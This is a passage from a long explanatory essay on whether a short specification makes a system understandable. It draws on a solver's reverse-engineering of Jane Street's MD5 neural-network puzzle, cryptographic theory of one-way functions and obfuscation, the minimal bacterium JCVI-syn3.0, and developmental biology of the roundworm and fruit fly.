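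Alex then reasoned that, to make the puzzle interesting, its maker would have needed a function that nobody could reverse by search alone, such as a hash function. He had also noticed that the layer widths repeated in 32 identical periods. He asked ChatGPT whether any common hash functions used 32 blocks of computation, and learned that nearly all do. He ran some strings through the network, computed several kinds of hash for the same strings with ordinary programs, and found that the MD5 hashes matched the values in the second-to-last layer. The 32 periods were only a loose clue, since MD5 has 64 steps.

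He now had the hash of the hidden input, but not the input. The network gave the wrong hash for inputs longer than 32 characters, and he hoped to exploit the error. He matched every neuron to a variable in MD5 and traced the fault to the first seven layers, which store the length of the message. A length of 384 bits should appear as the bytes 128 and 1, because 384 = 128 + 1 × 256, but the network put the whole 384 in the first position. After two days he could describe a modified MD5 that reproduced the error, and it looked as hard to reverse as the original. When he wrote to Jane Street, he learned that the bug was an accident.

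The designers had left hints that the input was two lowercase English words separated by a space. Alex had already tried every pair from a list of the 10,000 most common words, or 100 million combinations. He found the answer with a longer list. It was "bitter lesson", the title of a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton.

### Recognising MD5

Alex found the short specification because he had good reason to suspect a hash function and could look up the common ones. Simplification had removed most of the network, but a tangle of 20,000 variables remained, and nothing in the solver's output resembled Rivest's three-page specification. If Jane Street had invented a new hash function with an equally short specification, comparing the network with known functions would have failed.

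Someone might still have recovered the specification from the weights. Jane Street reports that some solvers worked out how the network does addition, which takes about 20 layers for each sum. With enough patience, someone might have worked out the remaining operations too. Alex mapped the network neuron by neuron only after he had MD5 to compare it with.

The match also didn't prove that the network computed MD5 on every input. Two unrelated functions would almost never produce the same 128-bit hash by chance, so a few matching strings were strong evidence that the network computed MD5 on similar inputs. But it didn't compute MD5 on inputs of more than 32 characters, so anyone who relied on the comparison alone would have had a short description of the network that was slightly wrong.

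### Working back from the hash

By the end, Alex could predict the network's output by running MD5 and explain its mechanism. He could also have made the network accept a different phrase by replacing the stored bytes with that phrase's hash. He still could not calculate the hidden input from the stored hash. He could only guess inputs and check them, and he succeeded because the designers had picked the input from a small set.

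Without such a hint, the search is infeasible. Rivest conjectured that finding a message with a given hash would take about 2^128 operations. Cryptographers have since broken MD5's resistance to a different attack, finding two messages with the same hash. Turner and Chen (2011), in *Updated Security Considerations for the MD5 Message-Digest and the HMAC-MD5 Algorithms*, report that an ordinary computer could do this in ten seconds or less. The best attack they cite for finding a message with a given hash takes 2^123.4 operations. A machine that performed a billion billion of these each second would need more than 400 billion years. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks*, have improved the theoretical attack on the full function.

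SAT solvers, the tool Alex used, don't get close to inverting the full function either. Zaikin (2026), in *Preimage attacks on round-reduced MD5, SHA-1, and SHA-256*, inverted the first 29 of MD5's 64 steps. The previous record, 28 steps, was set in 2012. To add one step, Zaikin constructed 31 problems of intermediate difficulty and tuned the solver on the easier ones.

MD5's predecessor, MD4, is much weaker. It has 48 steps, and *Inverting Cryptographic Hash Functions via Cube-and-Conquer* (Zaikin, 2022) inverts a 43-step version on a personal computer. The attack forces some of the intermediate register values to equal a constant, which doesn't work on MD5. The two specifications are about equally long. Rivest's main changes in MD5 were to add a fourth round of 16 steps, give every step its own constant, and have each step add the result of the previous one. How hard a function is to reverse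 depends on details like these, which have almost no effect on its description length.

### One-way functions and pseudorandom generators

MD5 has a fixed output size, so "hard to invert" can only mean that inverting it takes too much computation in practice. The exact definition of a one-way function concerns inputs of growing length. "Easy to compute" means computable in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. "Hard to invert" means that when any polynomial-time method is given the output for a random *n*-bit input, its chance of finding an input that produces that output eventually falls below 1/*n*, 1/*n*² and every other fixed power of 1/*n* as *n* grows.

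Multiplying large primes is one of many candidate one-way functions, but nobody has proved that any of them is one-way. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) calls the existence of one-way functions the most important open problem in cryptography.

Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. No efficient test can distinguish a generator's output from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. The output string has a short description, the generator and the seed. Anyone who has both can produce the string quickly, so it is not deep in Bennett's sense. But someone who has only the string can't efficiently find the description or even tell that there is one.

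*On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (Zimand, 2024) gives a simple argument for this. Suppose an efficient program could compress most strings almost as far as their Kolmogorov complexity allows. It would compress a million bits from a pseudorandom generator with a 100-bit seed to perhaps a few hundred bits, but would need almost a million bits to describe a million coin tosses. The program could then tell the two apart, which by definition no efficient program can do. Zimand also proves that one-way functions exist exactly when there is some efficient way of generating strings on which every efficient compressor often falls well short of the best possible compression.

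Liu and Pass prove a similar result for a version of Kolmogorov complexity that counts only programs that finish within a polynomial time limit. Unlike the unlimited version, this one can always be calculated by trying every program up to the length of the string, but there are too many programs for the search to be practical. One-way functions exist exactly when every efficient algorithm for calculating this complexity is wrong on at least a small share of strings. The share can be small because nearly all strings are incompressible. An algorithm that always answers "no short description" is therefore close to right almost every time, and the hard part is finding the few strings that do have short descriptions.

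These theorems apply to someone who has a product and wants a short description of it. A biologist with a sequenced genome and an engineer with the training code already have one short description. If they wanted another, such as a compact account of the algorithm that a trained network runs, they would be in Alex's position. The theorems show that, if one-way functions exist, no efficient method can find a short description in every case where one exists, but they do not show that genomes or networks are among the hard cases.

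### Program obfuscation

Unlike a pseudorandom string, a network or an organism does something, and people can watch it work and take it apart. Program obfuscation extends the problem to things that run. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) defines an obfuscator as something that turns a program into another one that does the same thing but is in some sense unintelligible.

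The strongest form of obfuscation would make having the code no more useful than being able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. Their proof relies on programs that output a secret when given the code of any program that behaves as they do. Someone with an obfuscated copy can learn the secret by running the copy on its own code, but someone who can only submit inputs has no such code to submit.

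Indistinguishability obfuscation, a weaker version, requires only that no efficient test can tell apart the obfuscated forms of two programs that have the same size and always give the same outputs. Suppose one program is clear but padded with useless instructions, and the other is tangled. A reader given the obfuscated form of the clear program can efficiently learn nothing from it that they couldn't also have learned efficiently from the tangled one. The short specification still exists, and the obfuscated program still has low Kolmogorov complexity if the obfuscator takes its random choices from a pseudorandom generator with a short seed.

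Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, showed how to build such an obfuscator if four problems are hard enough:

- telling certain products of secret exponents from random values, in a pair of algebraic groups linked by a special map;
- telling linear equations with a small error in each from random data;
- doing the same when only a few of the equations contain errors, but those errors can be large;
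- telling the output of a very simple pseudorandom generator, in which each output bit depends on a fixed number of seed bits, from random bits.

Earlier constructions relied on new assumptions invented for the purpose, and cryptographers broke several of them. The four assumptions used by Jain and colleagues have survived attack for longer but are still unproven. Less established assumptions continue to fail. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview recovered working signing keys for two test cases of HAWK, a digital signature scheme under consideration as a US standard. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), the attack affected no system in use.

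Jane Street's network isn't obfuscated in this formal sense. A plot of the layer widths showed its repeating blocks, and Alex could match neurons to variables once he knew what to look for.

### The objection that the puzzle was designed to be hard

Jane Street wanted a network that would resist the usual methods, and it used a function that a cryptographer had designed to be irreversible. Natural selection favours organisms that reproduce, and gradient descent favours weights that reduce the loss, but neither rewards a system for being hard to read. A defender of the argument from a short specification can therefore reasonably call the puzzle unrepresentative.

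Cryptographic theory partly supports this objection. If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom functions, whose outputs no efficient procedure can distinguish from random ones. If a network could learn to predict such a function from examples of its inputs and outputs, training the network would be an efficient way to make that distinction. So training on examples alone can't produce a network that computes an unknown pseudorandom function. Gradient descent also depends on slopes, and Jane Street points out that a network of logic gates doesn't provide them.

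The objection therefore seriously weakens any claim that trained networks are likely to have something like MD5 hidden inside them. It does less to show that they are easy to understand, because a function can be learnable and still have a mechanism that nobody can understand. For example, *AlgoZoo*, a collection of small trained networks from the AI safety research group ARC, includes models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that researchers do not yet fully understand, although nobody designed them to resist analysis.

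The puzzle's design also made it easier in some ways. The weights are whole numbers, the same block repeats exactly, each neuron has a definite role, and anyone can look up the hash function. Jane Street chose MD5 as a compromise, because a much more complicated program would have left solvers with little hope. Alex's success is therefore weak evidence that people could reverse-engineer a network that nobody had designed to be solved.

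## A bacterium with 473 genes

The biologists who built the bacterium JCVI-syn3.0 wanted a cell so simple that they could work out what every one of its genes does, whereas Jane Street designed its network as a puzzle. *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* (Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues, 2016) describes the cell, whose genome has 531,560 DNA letters and 473 genes. Of these genes, 438 code for proteins and 35 for RNA molecules that the cell uses directly. At two bits per letter, the sequence takes up about 133 kilobytes, a third of the space needed for a million digits of pi. It was the smallest genome of any cell then known to grow on its own in the laboratory, and it still holds that record, according to *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* (Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026).

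### Four attempts at a smaller genome

The team, mostly at the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI) in California, started from JCVI-syn1.0, a bacterium it had made in 2010 with a chemically synthesised copy of the *Mycoplasma mycoides* genome. Mycoplasmas are parasites that get most of their nutrients from their hosts, so their genomes are already small. JCVI-syn1.0's had 901 genes and just over a million letters.

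The researchers based the first design on existing knowledge of bacterial genes and some data from transposons. A transposon is a piece of DNA that inserts itself into a genome and disrupts the gene where it lands. If the cell survives, it can apparently do without that gene. The researchers removed 440 genes that looked dispensable and divided the remaining 483,000 letters into eight segments. They then tested each segment in a cell whose other seven segments came from syn1.0. Only one of the eight produced living cells, and those grew poorly. Hutchison and colleagues concluded that they had not known enough to design a minimal genome from first principles.

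One of the mistakes involved four genes for a transporter that brings in nucleosides, from which the cell makes DNA and RNA. The existing records listed it as a transporter for certain sugars. A cell with plenty of glucose should not need those sugars, and the transposon data seemed to confirm that it could lose the genes. Cells without the transporter survive, but they grow so slowly that others soon outnumber them.

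To find more of these "quasi-essential" genes, the team collected about 80,000 colonies, each with a transposon in one place, and grew a sample of the cells for more than 40 generations. It classed a gene as quasi-essential if disrupted copies were common at the start but had disappeared by the end. The first count was 240 essential genes, 229 quasi-essential and 432 dispensable.

The second design kept the quasi-essential genes. All eight segments now worked separately, but a genome combining them did not produce a living cell. The likely reason was redundancy, in which two genes can each do the same essential job. The cell survives losing either gene, so disrupting one at a time makes both look dispensable, but it dies if it loses both. Testing every pair among 901 genes would have required more than 400,000 double deletions. Instead, the researchers combined old and new segments until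 they had a living cell, repeated the transposon test in that cell, and looked for genes that had become important because their partners were gone. They chose 26 to restore. The third design worked only with a trimmed version of one original segment. The fourth removed another 37 genes and became syn3.0.

The finished genome includes 111 genes that the first design left out and omits 100 that the first design kept. The cells double about every three hours, compared with one hour for syn1.0, and unexpectedly grow into long filaments and large bubbles. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* (Breuer, Earnest and colleagues, 2019) describes a modified version, syn3A, that corrects these faults. Its genome has 493 genes and 543,000 letters, and its cells double in about 105 minutes.

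At JCVI's *Minimal Cell Workshop* (2026), Enguang Fu and colleagues reported that the deletions had also removed several promoters, the places where a cell starts copying genes into RNA. Syn3A therefore makes less of some proteins whose genes are intact, which may be one reason it grows slowly.

### The genes of unknown function

Hutchison and colleagues sorted the 473 genes by how confident they were about each one's function:

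| Class | Genes | What the researchers could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalog | 232 | Strong match to a protein family with an established function |
| Probable | 58 | Weaker match, with consistent support from other evidence |
| Putative | 34 | Several kinds of evidence, not all of it convincing |
| Generic | 84 | Recognisable type of protein, but unclear what it acts on or what it is for |
| Unknown | 65 | No reliable indication of what the protein does |

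The widely repeated figure of 149 genes of unknown function is the sum of the last two classes, so it includes genes for proteins that are clearly transporters but whose cargo nobody had identified. By a stricter standard, the team could not place 79 genes even in a broad category such as metabolism. Of these, 19 were essential and 36 were necessary for fast growth.

The number has fallen since, but later counts use different definitions, so they are not directly comparable. *Data Incompleteness May form a Hard-to-Overcome Barrier to Decoding Life's Mechanism* mentions a computer analysis that proposed functions for 66 of the 149. *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell* (Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) counts 87 genes with unclear functions among syn3A's 452 protein-coding genes. In the most recent count, from August 2026, Mushegian and colleagues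 put the unexplained share of syn3.0's proteins at about 15 per cent. They compared the sequences and predicted shapes of 56 proteins that had no useful description with databases of known proteins. They found informative similarities for 16, which leaves 40. Forty may be too low, because the 16 are untested predictions, and several of them identify only what a protein resembles.

### Simulating the whole cell

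The cell has so few genes that simulating nearly everything known to happen in it became practical. In 2022, Zaida Luthey-Schulten's group at the University of Illinois published a model of syn3A with more than 7,000 reactions. It covers nutrient uptake, metabolism, DNA replication, RNA production and breakdown, protein production and membrane growth.

The program models metabolism with equations for how fast each concentration changes. Genes and their RNA copies are present in such small numbers that chance matters, so the program uses random numbers to decide when each event happens. Two simulated cells with the same starting point therefore develop differently. One version assumes that the cell's contents are well mixed and simulates a whole cell cycle in about four hours. A more detailed version gives every large molecule a position. Simulating the first 20 minutes of the cell's life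 with this version took eight to ten hours on a graphics processor, so the group stopped there.

The DNA sequence supplied the list of genes and the make-up of every RNA and protein. The group had to get the following from elsewhere:

- the outline of the cell and the positions of its 503 ribosomes, from electron microscope images of frozen cells;
- the starting number of each protein, mostly from measurements in syn3A;
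- the speeds of the reactions, mostly from experiments on related organisms;
- the starting concentrations of small molecules, mostly scaled from *E. coli*;
- the composition of the growth medium.

Some of these values also needed adjustment. Measurements had found 227 copies of an enzyme that splits sugar molecules, but the researchers raised the number to 775, based on the enzyme's concentration in *E. coli*, to make the reaction speeds consistent. Where a necessary reaction had no known gene, they assumed that one of the uncharacterised proteins carries it out.

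Only part of this list is outside information in the sense of the bound on Kolmogorov complexity. The genome largely implies the reaction speeds, because a gene specifies a protein's amino acid sequence, which together with the laws of physics largely determines how fast the protein works. Deriving thousands of these speeds would take a formidable amount of computation, and the group used measurements instead. The growth medium does come from outside. Syn3A can't make most of its own lipids, and researchers at the University of Groningen reported at the JCVI workshop that about 60 per cent of the lipid molecules in its membrane are cholesterol, a proportion that depends on the medium and not on the genome. The first syn3.0 cell also needed an existing cell. The team transplanted the synthetic genome into a related bacterium, *Mycoplasma capricolum*, whose ribosomes and other machinery began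 reading it.

In the 2022 simulations, the cell's surface area doubled in 97 minutes on average, close to the measured doubling time of 105 minutes. In the detailed version, an average RNA molecule lasted about two minutes, as it does in a related species. Most proteins roughly doubled in number over a cycle, which is necessary for daughter cells to resemble their parent. This last result is partly built in, because the model uses the measured number of each protein to set how often the cell copies its gene into RNA.

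The model also had clear failures. In growing cells, Thornburg and colleagues measured more than three copies of the region where DNA copying begins for every copy of the region where it ends. The model allowed at most two, because it required a chromosome to be complete before copying could start again. It also had no mechanism for dividing the cell and very little regulation. Of the 207 simulated cells, 33 stalled when they ran out of a molecule that syn3A uses both to take in glucose and to recharge the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Adding back glucokinase, an enzyme lost when JCVI shrank the genome, rescued these cells in the simulation. Experimenters can test this prediction, but nobody had done so when the paper appeared.

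*Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) presents the group's newer model, which follows the cell in three dimensions through a complete cycle, including division. R&D World reports that the simulated cycle was on average within two minutes of the real one. But the group used fluorescence images of real cells to constrain how the simulated ones grow, and JCVI's announcement describes repeated rounds of comparing the simulations with experiments and refining them. The close match therefore shows that the known parts and the measurements fit together well, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the cycle from the DNA. In October 2026 researchers were still working on adding the protein ring that helps many bacteria divide, and on enzymes whose activity changes when other molecules bind to them.

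The unknown genes may be important even if the simulation matches the real cell well. The 2022 simulation produces every protein, including those whose function is unknown, but these can take part in a reaction only if the researchers have assumed a role for them. Deleting an essential gene with no assumed role would kill the real cell, but the simulated cell would presumably survive.

### How much the short genome helped

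Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who was not involved in the simulations, told Quanta Magazine (2022) that most cells had been too complex to model accurately, and that modellers struggle when they don't know what a cell's parts are. Syn3A has fewer parts, and going from 901 genes to 473 cuts the number of possible pairs of genes by almost three quarters, from about 405,000 to 112,000. The functions of 19 per cent of syn3A's protein genes are unclear, compared with 38 per cent of the genes in *E. coli*. In this respect the argument from a short specification has some support, because a smaller genome made a nearly complete model feasible.

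The exact number of letters in the genome matters less. Hutchison and colleagues rearranged the genes in about an eighth of the genome, and the cells grew about as fast as syn1.0. They also rewrote a part containing three essential genes, using different three-letter codes for the same amino acids, and this had no noticeable effect on growth. Some of the 133 kilobytes therefore describe details that make little difference to the cell. But biologists can know every letter of an essential gene without knowing what its protein does.

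Perhaps this is only because too few people have done the experiments. Daniel Gibson, one of the cell's creators, told Chemistry World (*Stripped down bacterium has fewest genes of any replicating organism*) that its relative simplicity should make the missing functions easier to find. Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, proposed many of these functions by asking what jobs a cell has to get done, as an engineer would. They attribute part of the difficulty to evolution, which builds new functions out of whatever structures already exist. Mushegian and colleagues found most of the 56 unexplained proteins fairly ordinary in size and structure. One of them probably transports a sugar or components of DNA and RNA. In 2019, Breuer and colleagues recommended experiments to identify the cell's missing transporters as an immediate priority, but seven years later researchers could still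 only guess what this protein carries.

This reply is largely right about syn3.0. Nothing about these genes suggests a barrier like the one that protects the input to a hash function, and 473 is few enough for researchers to study each gene individually. But the short genome was not enough by itself to show what the genes do. Most of the known functions came from comparing syn3.0's genes with genes already studied in other organisms, much as Alex identified MD5 by comparing the network with hash functions he could look up. This method fails when no similar gene can be found. Mushegian and colleagues found no recognisable conserved section in 61 per cent of the unexplained proteins, compared with 11 per cent of all the proteins in syn3.0.

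Even a good match can leave the function unclear. One essential gene codes for a protein that resembles a bacterial toxin but differs at all four amino acids the toxin needs to work. Some genes may appear essential only because disrupting them disturbs their neighbours, but Mushegian and colleagues don't think that explains this gene. They infer that the protein has another function, which experiments still have to identify.

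## The development of the roundworm and the fruit fly embryo

The simulations of syn3A follow one cell until it divides. In 1994, the developmental biologist Lewis Wolpert asked in *Science* whether people could predict how a whole animal embryo would develop if they had a total description of the fertilised egg, including its complete DNA sequence and the location of every protein and RNA molecule. Wolpert thought that they might. They would perhaps have to compute the behaviour of every cell, which would be a formidable task, but a simplified account of cell behaviour might be enough.

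Wolpert's list includes proteins and RNA from the mother, which are information from outside the genome. Even a successful prediction would therefore not show that the genome alone is enough.

Rosenberg (1997), in *Reductionism Redux*, defends Wolpert's programme and first asks what "computable" should mean. In one sense an embryo is trivially computable, because it is a machine that turns molecules into an organism, and some computable function describes what it does. Even a believer in vital forces could accept that, since the function could include those forces. Rosenberg therefore adds two conditions. The calculation must start from molecules and rely only on cell behaviour that it can derive from them. It must also use only a fairly small number of genes and rules for combining them.

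Much of Rosenberg's optimism comes from an experiment by Walter Gehring's group on a fruit fly gene called *eyeless*. The group switched the gene on in parts of the fly where it is normally inactive, and eyes grew on the wings, legs and antennae. Cells in these eyes responded to light. The matching mouse gene had the same effect in flies. Rosenberg reasons that if switching on one gene can create an eye, then the eye is surely computable in principle. But the experimenters only switched on the gene, and the fly's own cells carried out the rest of the eye's development.

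Gehring estimated that about 2,500 genes take part in making the eye. Rosenberg concedes that if they interacted according to 2^2500 different rules, a number with 753 digits, the calculation would be useless for both practice and explanation. Experiments would have to show whether they do, and he leaves open whether anyone can carry out Wolpert's programme. More recently, Biasuz, Leggio and colleagues wrote in *The “computable egg”* that models are starting to explain in physical terms how the genome controls each cell's behaviour in an embryo.

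### A worm with every cell on record

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* comes closer than any other animal to having the total description that Wolpert imagined. Its genome has about 100 million letters, or 25 megabytes, almost 200 times the size of syn3.0's. The worm is a millimetre long and transparent, so people can watch its cells divide. By 1983 John Sulston and his colleagues had traced every cell division from the egg to the adult. A hermaphrodite, the common form of the worm, makes 1,090 cells apart from its eggs and sperm. Of these, 131 die on schedule, leaving 959. In 1986 John White and his colleagues published a map of the connections among the worm's 302 neurons, traced through thousands of electron microscope images.

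The divisions are nearly the same in every worm. Each cell therefore has a name, and a researcher can find it in another animal, destroy it with a laser and see what goes wrong. The record also helped geneticists find the genes that control cell death. They knew which 131 cells should die, so they could recognise mutants in which those cells survived. But a list of divisions doesn't include a rule that generates them, and a researcher can't use it to predict how a worm with an altered gene will develop.

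*Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* reports that the connections between neurons are also much the same from worm to worm, and calls a wiring diagram probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but perhaps not sufficient. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They bred worms whose neurons become active under purple light and glow more brightly when active. In each worm they stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes, and recorded how the others responded. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, two thirds of all the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, stimulating one neuron affected the other consistently enough to pass a strict statistical test.

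The researchers simulated the network to see what responses the wiring would predict. They took the strength of each connection from the wiring diagram, estimated from gene activity whether it excites or inhibits, and made standard assumptions about timing. Signals in the simulation could travel along every path, including indirect ones. Pairs with large predicted responses did tend to have larger responses in the worm, but the overall agreement was poor. Randi and colleagues measured it with R², which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average response for every pair. The wiring-based predictions scored below 0.

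To test whether the mismatch came from wrong estimates of connection strength, the researchers adjusted the strengths and signs to fit the measured responses, without allowing any new connections. The agreement improved but was still poor. One reason is that neurons also release small proteins, called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with the right receptor. A neuron named RID has few outgoing connections, all weak, yet many neurons responded when the researchers stimulated it. In mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally, several of these responses shrank or disappeared, and signals in general followed the wiring somewhat more closely. The team identified 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through neuropeptides.

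The worms in these experiments were immobilised, and even when free they crawled at a fifth of the normal speed or less, so their signals may differ from those of healthy worms. The simulation's assumptions about timing could also explain some of the mismatch. But some of it is visible without any simulation, because many pairs of neurons are directly connected in the wiring diagram, yet stimulating one reliably had no effect on the other.

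The measured responses predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than the wiring did, but the atlas came from stimulating the finished system and recording what happened. Newer models also rely on such recordings. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* simulates a core group of neurons that control crawling, stimulates them one at a time and compares the results with the atlas by Randi and colleagues. Without any stimulus, the simulated neurons for forward movement settle at higher activity than those for reversing, which matches other evidence that the worm's nervous system favours going forward. BAAIWorm, which a group in Beijing published in 2024, connects a model of 136 neurons to a simulated body in fluid. The group adjusted the connections until the neurons' activity resembled recordings from real worms, so a lifelike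 crawl in such a model is not a prediction from the genome, or even from the wiring.

### How a fly embryo marks positions

In the fruit fly, biologists have been able to explain one stage of development in much more depth. About two hours after fertilisation, the embryo is a single large cell with thousands of nuclei near its surface. Each nucleus has to "know" how far it is from the front, because a cell near the front should become part of the head and one further back part of the abdomen. The embryo solves the problem as follows:

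1. While the egg is forming, neighbouring cells in the mother supply it with RNA copies of a gene called *bicoid*, which stay at the front end.
2. After fertilisation, the egg makes Bicoid protein from this RNA. The protein spreads backwards and becomes scarcer with distance from the front.
3. Each nucleus is exposed to the concentration at its own position. Two other signals from the mother, Nanos and Torso-like, act mainly at the back and at the two ends.
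4. The three signals control four "gap genes", named *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *giant* and *knirps*. The gap genes' proteins also switch one another up or down, which produces broad overlapping bands of each protein along the embryo.
5. The combination of gap proteins at each position controls the pair-rule genes, which become active in narrow stripes. One of them, *even-skipped*, has seven stripes. The stripes mark out the segments of the future body.

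Wolpert proposed in the late 1960s that the concentrations of certain chemicals vary gradually across an embryo, and that cells respond to the local concentration as a signal of their position. Nobody had found such a chemical at the time.

A single gap protein gives only a rough idea of position. Krüppel, for example, is most abundant in the middle of the embryo and fades towards both ends, so an intermediate level is equally consistent with two places. Petkova, Tkačik and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Decoding of Cellular Identities in a Genetic Network*, calculated how much better a nucleus could do with all four. They measured the four proteins in 38 normal embryos at the same stage and recorded, for each position *x*, the average levels and how much they vary together. Bayes' rule then turns a set of four levels, *g*, into a probability for each position:

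P(*x*|*g*) = P(*g*|*x*) P(*x*) / P(*g*)

P(*g*|*x*) comes from the measurements, and P(*x*) is the same for every position. With all four proteins, the result is a single sharp peak at almost every position, with an error of about 1 per cent of the embryo's length, which is less than the distance between neighbouring cells.

This doesn't prove that the embryo uses the information, so Petkova and colleagues removed the mother's three signals one or two at a time, producing six kinds of mutant. They measured the gap proteins in each and applied the rule from normal embryos unchanged. If the mutant embryos use the same rule, a pair-rule stripe should appear wherever the protein levels imply a position that normally has one. In mutants without Bicoid, for instance, the levels 23 per cent of the way along the embryo imply a position of 75 per cent, where the seventh *even-skipped* stripe normally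 forms. As predicted, these mutants have an extra copy of that stripe near the front.

The team compared predicted and measured positions for 70 stripes across the six mutants, and nearly all agreed to within the natural variation between embryos. The method missed three stripes and predicted three that didn't appear. It had no adjustable numbers to improve the fit. An older description of the gap genes treats each as either on or off in a given region. When the team simplified its data this way, positions became ambiguous even in normal embryos, and the mutant predictions failed.

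So we can predict this step very well without knowing how it works. The calculation leaves out the stretches of DNA that respond to the gap proteins, and Petkova and colleagues describe their approach as a way around the mechanism's complexity. What counts as optimal also depends on what a cell can measure. *Neighborhood-informed positional information for precise cell identity specification* gets a more accurate position by including the levels in neighbouring cells.

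### Deriving the gap gene network from one objective

In *Deriving a genetic regulatory network from an optimization principle*, Sokolowski, Gregor and colleagues (2025) also tried to derive the mechanism. They looked for the network of gap genes that would give nuclei the most information about their positions, then compared it with the real fly. This is the strongest case in biology for the idea that a short objective can reveal how something works.

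Their objective is the positional information, the average of log₂ [P(*x*|*g*) / P(*x*)]. It measures how many bits of information the four protein levels, *g*, give about a nucleus's position, *x*. The model has a row of 70 nuclei, so protein levels that identified the position with certainty would give log₂ 70, or about 6.1 bits.

Each gap gene in the model responds to seven inputs: the mother's three signals and the four gap proteins, including its own. Two numbers describe each response: the concentration at which the input takes effect and how strongly it raises or lowers the gene's activity. The four genes therefore have 56 such numbers in total. For any choice of these numbers, the program simulates the embryo, including the random variation that comes from having few molecules, and calculates the positional information. It then changes one number at a time and keeps every improvement.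 It also occasionally keeps a change for the worse, but less often as the search goes on, so that it doesn't settle too early on a mediocre network.

The search found a network that closely resembles the fly's. Its four proteins form bands of similar shape in similar places, and it reaches 4.2 bits, compared with 4.2 to 4.3 bits in measurements of real embryos. It also has many of the same interactions. *Hunchback* and *knirps* strongly suppress each other, as do *giant* and *Krüppel*, and *hunchback* activates itself. The researchers drew about 1.6 million networks at random and estimated that the probability of such a network reaching 4 bits is far below one in a million.

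The objective was not the only thing they put in. They also fixed the following, mostly from measurements:

- how fast each gene can make RNA and protein and how fast these break down, which limits a nucleus to about 6,000 copies of each gap protein;
- the shape of the mother's three signals;
- the spacing of the nuclei, the times at which they divide and the moment at which the embryo reads the proteins;
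- the average activity of the gap genes, about 20 per cent of the maximum;
- the general form of the equations for how one gene affects another.

Experiments such as those of Petkova and colleagues had already suggested that the fly uses positional information almost perfectly, and they informed the choice of objective. The Austrian institute's press release on idw, a German science news service, describes the model as nearly two decades in the making.

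Some features that the researchers first took as given turned out to follow from the objective. With only one or two gap genes, no network reached 4 bits. Networks with three could match the real embryo's total, but they all had places where the error jumped above 5 to 10 per cent of the embryo's length. A fifth gene added little. When the researchers also optimized how easily proteins spread between nuclei, the best values were close to the measured one.

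Sokolowski and colleagues also guided the search for the fly-like network. They first added a weak pull towards the measured pattern, then removed it and checked that the network was still at a peak of positional information. Without the pull, they repeatedly found networks with a broadly similar layout, but also many with quite different patterns that carry about as much information. The objective therefore doesn't single out the fly's network. Early experiments suggest that the bands in related insects are shifted or swapped, so these insects may use some of the alternatives, but nobody has yet made a precise comparison.

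In their preprint, Sokolowski, Gregor and colleagues (2023) list details of the fly's pattern that the model gets wrong, such as a double peak of Giant near the front and a bump of Hunchback at the very back. Fitting all the model's parameters directly to the fly's pattern did not remove these errors, so the equations are probably too simple.

Within these limits, the result is impressive, because one sentence about what the network is for made more than 50 unknown numbers predictable. But that sentence was not enough to determine which parts to put in the model. Biologists had already identified those parts, and measurements of the fly were also needed to pick its network from the alternatives.

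### Reused instructions and repeated parts

The fly's segments suggest a more general reason for optimism. A short specification can't describe every part of a large product separately, so it has to reuse instructions. The product should then have repeated parts and symmetries, and anyone who understands one copy of a part should understand most of the others.

This argument requires a specification that is short compared with the product, but the worm's genome is long compared with its wiring. A table with a 1 or a 0 for each ordered pair of the 302 neurons has 91,204 entries and takes up about 11 kilobytes, while the genome takes up 25 megabytes. The genome also has to specify many other things, but its length alone does not force any repetition in the wiring. Mammals do meet the requirement, because their brains have far more connections than their genomes have letters. Even when instructions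 are reused, the product may not visibly repeat. The pi program applies the same few operations millions of times, and the digits it produces still look random.

*Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) gives a different reason to expect regular products. A monkey hitting keys at random on a keyboard with *M* keys has a 1/*M*^1000 chance of typing a particular string of 1,000 digits. But if a computer runs what the monkey types, a 21-character command can print "01" 500 times, and the monkey has a 1/*M*^21 chance of typing that command. Random changes to a program are therefore much more likely to produce outputs with short descriptions than outputs that need long ones. Mutations are random changes to a genome, and the cell turns the genome into a product much as the computer turns a program into an output.

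Johnston and colleagues express this as an upper limit on the probability that a random genome produces the form *p*:

P(*p*) ≤ 2^(−*a*K̃(*p*) − *b*)

K̃(*p*) is a practical estimate of the form's Kolmogorov complexity. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the system but not on the form. In one example, *a* is 0.75 and *b* is 0, so an increase of 8 in K̃(*p*) lowers the limit by a factor of 2^6, or 64.

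They tested the idea with a simulation in which square tiles stick together into larger shapes. Evolution in the simulation favoured shapes of exactly 16 tiles, and all 13,079,255 of these were equally fit. Only 17 of them have the highest degrees of symmetry, yet those 17 made up about 30 per cent of the outcomes. They were this common because mutations produced them far more often, not because natural selection favoured them.

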